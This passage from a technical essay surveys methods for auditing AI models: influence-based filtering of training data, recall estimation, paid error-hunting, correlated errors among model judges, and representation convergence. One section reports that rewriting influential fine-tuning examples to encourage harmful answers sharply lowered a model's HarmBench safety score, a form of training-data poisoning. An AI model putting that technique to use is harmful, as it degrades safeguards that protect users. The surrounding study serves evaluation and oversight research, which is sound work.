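Kowal and colleagues simplify this score into a similarity search in three steps. They drop the Hessian, then ignore differences in how the model's settings affect the representations of the two inputs, and finally replace the remaining gradient with the training example's own activations. This leaves v · a(z), which they call the vector filter. It measures how far the example points in the direction of the concept. The derivation does not bound the error from these steps, so whether the filter still tracks influence has to be tested.

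Researchers fine-tuned two models on four datasets, each half normal and half bad examples, and used the scores to decide which examples to remove. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The vector filter did well when the bad examples were close to the test questions, as with misaligned opinions. It sometimes failed completely when the bad examples were incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems, which have little obvious connection to "evil".

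On a collection of human-written conversations, however, the vector filter gave the best result. Fine-tuning on the full collection raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the filter rated safest gave the same score for following instructions and an "evil" score of 0.8. The filter took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with almost 20 minutes for Concept Influence. Both methods require the auditor to choose the concept in advance.

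### Rewriting the examples

Besides removing a training example, researchers can test its importance by changing what it teaches, as Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) did in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They wanted to control how often a model declines to answer questions that have no reliable answer, such as when artificial intelligence will take over the world. For each of four language models, they used influence functions to rank the fine-tuning examples by how much each should encourage or discourage this behaviour, then selected 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking.

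The researchers then trained new models from the same starting point, with the data in the same order. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. But when the researchers kept the questions and rewrote the responses, the models declined more often if the new responses declined and less often if they gave an answer. Both effects were larger than those from rewriting random examples.

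In a further experiment on refusing harmful requests, rewriting training examples changed the model's behaviour far more than deleting them. The unmodified model scored 0.841 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where a higher score is safer. Deleting the examples that influence functions predicted would help most lowered the score only to 0.825, while deleting random examples lowered it to 0.806. Rewriting the same helpful examples to encourage harmful answers lowered it to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for random examples. Influence functions had therefore identified examples that were effective to rewrite, although the deletion test did not show this. The results don't establish that the original answers caused the behaviour, since rewriting them gives the model something new to learn.

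Luo and colleagues also selected examples by their position along an internal direction associated with unanswerable questions. Rewriting these examples to give an answer worked about as well as rewriting those selected by influence, but rewriting them to decline worked much less well. The examples most like the target behaviour probably included many answers that already declined, so rewriting them changed little.

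## Checking the search against labels, people and other models

Each of these searches produces a list of inputs or training examples to check. A search's precision is the share of flagged inputs that turn out to be failures. Precision is easy to report, but it can be high even if the search missed most of the failures, because it depends only on what the search flagged. Recall is the share of all failures that the search finds, and you can't estimate it without checking inputs the search didn't flag.

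### What a random sample adds

Suppose an audit flags 5,000 of 100,000 inputs, and people check all 5,000 and find 3,000 failures, a precision of 60%. The auditor then picks 1,000 of the remaining inputs at random, and people find 20 failures among them.

| | Inputs | Checked | Failures found | Estimated failures in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Not flagged | 95,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 1,900 |

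The audit found about 3,000 of 4,900 failures, a recall of 61%. If the sample had contained 200 failures instead of 20, the estimated recall would have been 14%, and precision would still have been 60%.

Another sample of 1,000 would probably contain a slightly different number of failures. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) method gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.2% to 3.1% for the failure rate among unflagged inputs. That corresponds to about 1,200 to 2,900 missed failures and a recall of 51% to 72%. With four times as many labels and the same failure rate, the recall range would narrow to 56% to 67%.

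Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, discusses the same problem in document searches. A small sample of the documents a search didn't retrieve may contain nothing relevant, which makes recall look perfect. People who evaluate their own search therefore have an incentive to keep the sample small. A confidence interval shows how weak that evidence is. If the auditor had checked only 100 unflagged inputs and found no failures, the interval would still allow for about 3,400 missed failures and a recall of 47%.

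This check requires many labels when failures are rare. Suppose the unflagged inputs include ten failures of a particularly serious kind. A sample of 1,000 has a 10% chance of containing any of them, and the auditor would need to label about 24,600 inputs for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Wrong labels also matter more when failures are rare. If 1% of the labels in the sample of 1,000 were wrong, about ten of the 20 apparent failures would really be correct outputs, and the estimated recall would rise to 76%. An error rate of 1% is plausible. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tests models on rough numerical estimates, a check of the answer key flagged 5.5% of the items as possible label errors.

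Even perfect labels apply only to a model's outputs. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) argue that testing outputs alone can miss weaknesses in a model's representations. In their experiments, these weaknesses became visible only when the researchers altered the models' activations or trained the models further on harmful examples.

### Paying people to find errors

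Random sampling measures recall, but it is a slow way to find failures in an accurate model. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) gives the example of a filter that keeps advertisements off web pages with hate speech. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains any. If the filter is right about 95% of both hateful and harmless pages, an auditor would have to inspect about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that the filter let through, and would also find about 1,000 harmless pages that it had blocked.

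Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes the practice of checking only the cases where a model is unsure. This misses the model's confident errors. Attenberg and colleagues paid people to look for these errors. In the first version, workers received one cent for every five web addresses they submitted and up to 50 cents for each page that trusted judges confirmed the classifier had got wrong. This version did not work well because the judging took up to a few hours and the workers couldn't tell how they were doing.

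The researchers then showed workers the classifier's answer immediately. Workers responded with mostly harmless pages that the classifier had blocked, which were easier to find than hateful pages it had missed. Some submitted random addresses and always insisted that the classifier was wrong. The final version had a separate task for each type of error and paid more when the classifier was more confident in its wrong answer.

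For comparison, student interns checked a random sample spread evenly across the classifier's confidence scores. They found errors in 9% of the pages for the hate speech classifier and 16% for the adult content classifier, compared with 27% and 25% of the pages that paid workers submitted. In a quarter of the errors that the workers found, the classifier had been completely confident that the page was harmless.

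The two methods also found different kinds of errors. A model trained to classify the workers' examples did well on other examples from the workers but poorly on examples from the random sample, and the reverse was also true. So the workers' examples were not just isolated oddities, and neither method could replace the other.

The difference in success rates probably overstates the workers' efficiency, because they could see the classifier's answer and discard a page before submitting it. Their submissions also can't be used to estimate recall, since they are not a random sample. Another limitation is that people look for the errors they can imagine. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* gives workers more guidance by deriving simple rules that approximate how the model makes its confident predictions, then challenging workers to find examples that contradict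 a rule.

People can also share blind spots. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compared the errors of people and image models on distorted pictures. People's errors overlapped more with other people's than with almost any model's. A person is therefore a fairly independent check on an image model, but adding a second person helps less than adding a fully independent check would.

### Whether a second model fails on different inputs

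A second model costs much less than a team of people. It can supply the embedding for a search, as CLIP does for Domino, or serve as a reference, as DINOv2 does in the search for CLIP's collisions. An auditor can also run two models on the same inputs and check the cases where their outputs differ. On a question with two possible answers, this exposes a failure in the audited model only if the second model answers correctly.

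Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often both models are wrong. If their failure rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models fail on exactly the same inputs. The table applies the formula to two models that each get 5,000 of 100,000 yes-or-no questions wrong.

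| Correlation between errors | Failures in common | Share of the first model's failures exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 1,200 | 76% |
| 0.4 | 2,150 | 57% |
| 0.56 | 2,910 | 42% |
| 1 | 5,000 | 0% |

Many of the disagreements will also be mistakes by the second model. At a correlation of 0.4, the models disagree on 5,700 questions, and the first model is right on about half of them.

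The errors of real models are far from independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

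Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure called CAPA, which also takes account of how confident the models are. For each question, they calculate the probability that two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own stated probabilities. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, c_obs. They compare this with c_exp, the agreement expected from two independent models that give the right answer the same average probability:

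CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose every question has four options and both models give the right one an average probability of 80%. Independent models would agree on the right option 64% of the time and on a wrong one about 1.3% of the time, so the expected agreement, c_exp, is about 0.653. If the observed agreement is 0.75, CAPA is about 0.28. The calculation assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, so one plausible wrong option can raise the score.

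Goel and colleagues sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

In the same study, nine models judged the free-text answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own on a multiple-choice version of the test, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arose because more accurate models also tended to be more similar to the judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model at 71% and a large Llama model at 67%, although the small Qwen model's multiple-choice accuracy was 41% and the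 Llama model's was 51%.

Kim and colleagues found a related distortion when they scored models by agreement with a judge's own answers. The scores overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because shared errors counted as correct, and understated the accuracy of stronger models, which lost points when they were right and the judge was wrong.

### More models and more recent ones

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had newer models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose correctly on about 92% of 400 pairs from a standard test. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and the models made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Errors by frontier models from different companies were about as correlated as errors by three Gemini models.

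The average correlation between a frontier judge and a small open-weight judge was only 0.07, but the small judges were right only about 66% of the time. Low correlation alone doesn't make a judge useful. A coin toss is independent of every model, but it would contradict half of a model's correct answers as well as half of its errors. A majority vote of the six frontier judges and five small ones was right 91.5% of the time, slightly below the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a set of safety comparisons where the frontier judges were much less accurate, the mixed group was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for those three.

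Larger groups add less than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another. To have a strong standard, Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people for each item. The value of a group of k judges with average error correlation ρ can be expressed as a number of independent votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

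Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Differences in item difficulty, measured by how much the people disagreed, explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall from independent voting.

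In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that correlations between pairs can also understate how often a large group fails together. Every model was wrong on 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems, more than twice the rate predicted from the pairwise correlations. That is only 17 problems, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. A wrong answer key would also make every model appear to fail, but label errors were not the main reason for the shared mistakes in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, and removing the suspect items changed the average error per item by only about 5%.

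Disagreement among many models can help find errors even when a majority vote doesn't improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best single model (84.3% versus 90.5%). But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so an auditor who sent every disagreement to a lawyer would have missed very few errors, though the lawyer might have had many questions to check.

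### Choosing a more independent second model

Choosing a model from another family has limited benefit. Gorbett and colleagues tested how 15 open-weight models judged whether claims were true, using both the models' own answers and probes trained on their activations. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in cross-family pairs. With another type of probe, this rate was slightly higher for cross-family pairs (8.9%) than for same-family pairs (8.4%).

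Reading the models' activations instead of their answers did not make their errors more independent either. After an adjustment for how often each method answered "true", the two models' own answers agreed in accepting 13.3% of false claims, and the two probes agreed in accepting 9.1%. The probes did better because they were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' answers, and a second probe exposed only about two fifths of the better probe's errors. The probes were trained with labels and the models answered without them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading activations.

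Testing for contradictions can find some shared errors without labels. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and also that it is greater than 72, they are both wrong about one of the claims. The number of such cases is a minimum for the number of shared errors. But if both models accept only the false claim, there is no contradiction and the test misses the error. On three of the datasets, contradictions accounted for only 5% to 39% of the probes' shared errors.

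Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, suggest choosing models by how differently they write. They compress two models' responses to the same prompt separately and then together. Compressing them together saves more space when the responses share more patterns. After correcting for length and character frequency, they found that models with less in common shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, though the average correlation was modest (−0.22). By majority vote, groups of five models chosen this way gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability. The method needs no labels, but an auditor still needs some to check whether the chosen models share a particular blind spot. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate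 the judges are and which mistakes they share.

### What convergence would mean for shared blind spots

Better models make more similar mistakes, possibly because their representations converge. Images and text record the same reality, and *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why networks should come to model it in the same way. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks can get closer to the best representation, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

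In a comparison of 78 image models, those that solved more tasks were more alike in which pictures they placed close together. Language models that were better at predicting text also matched image models more closely in a comparison of Wikipedia pictures with their captions.

They also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world of separate events. Suppose training makes the similarity between two observations reflect how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. Apart from a constant, the similarity is then

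log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If each occurs 1% of the time and they occur together 0.1% of the time, the ratio is 10. When every picture and every sentence identifies exactly one event, the ratios are the same for pictures and sentences, so both kinds of model end up with the same similarity structure. Real pictures and sentences leave things out, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly.

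Measured agreement between language and image models reached only 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Gröger and colleagues found that only agreement about neighbours survived calibration, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also notes that the link with performance is limited to measures of neighbour agreement. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the apparent convergence may come from spurious correlations. Huh and colleagues themselves point out that researchers' shared goals and hardware may push models in the same direction. Kim and colleagues think similar representations might explain shared errors, but they did not test this.

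If the hypothesis is right, better models should fail less often, but a second model may expose a smaller share of the failures that remain. The judges that Hossain and colleagues tested fit this pattern. The small open-weight judges have an accuracy of 66% and an average correlation of 0.20, which implies that two of them are both wrong about 16% of the time. For GPT, Claude and Grok, the figure is about 5%. But when one of these three is wrong, a second is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with about 47% for the small judges.

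Models that converged would also still have the gaps in their shared data. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to reflect the biases in their training data more accurately instead of exaggerating them, so those biases would remain. They also note that touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour. Two models trained only on touch could therefore agree perfectly and still give a red circle and a blue circle the same representation. A touch model from another company could not tell the circles apart either, though a model trained on photographs could.
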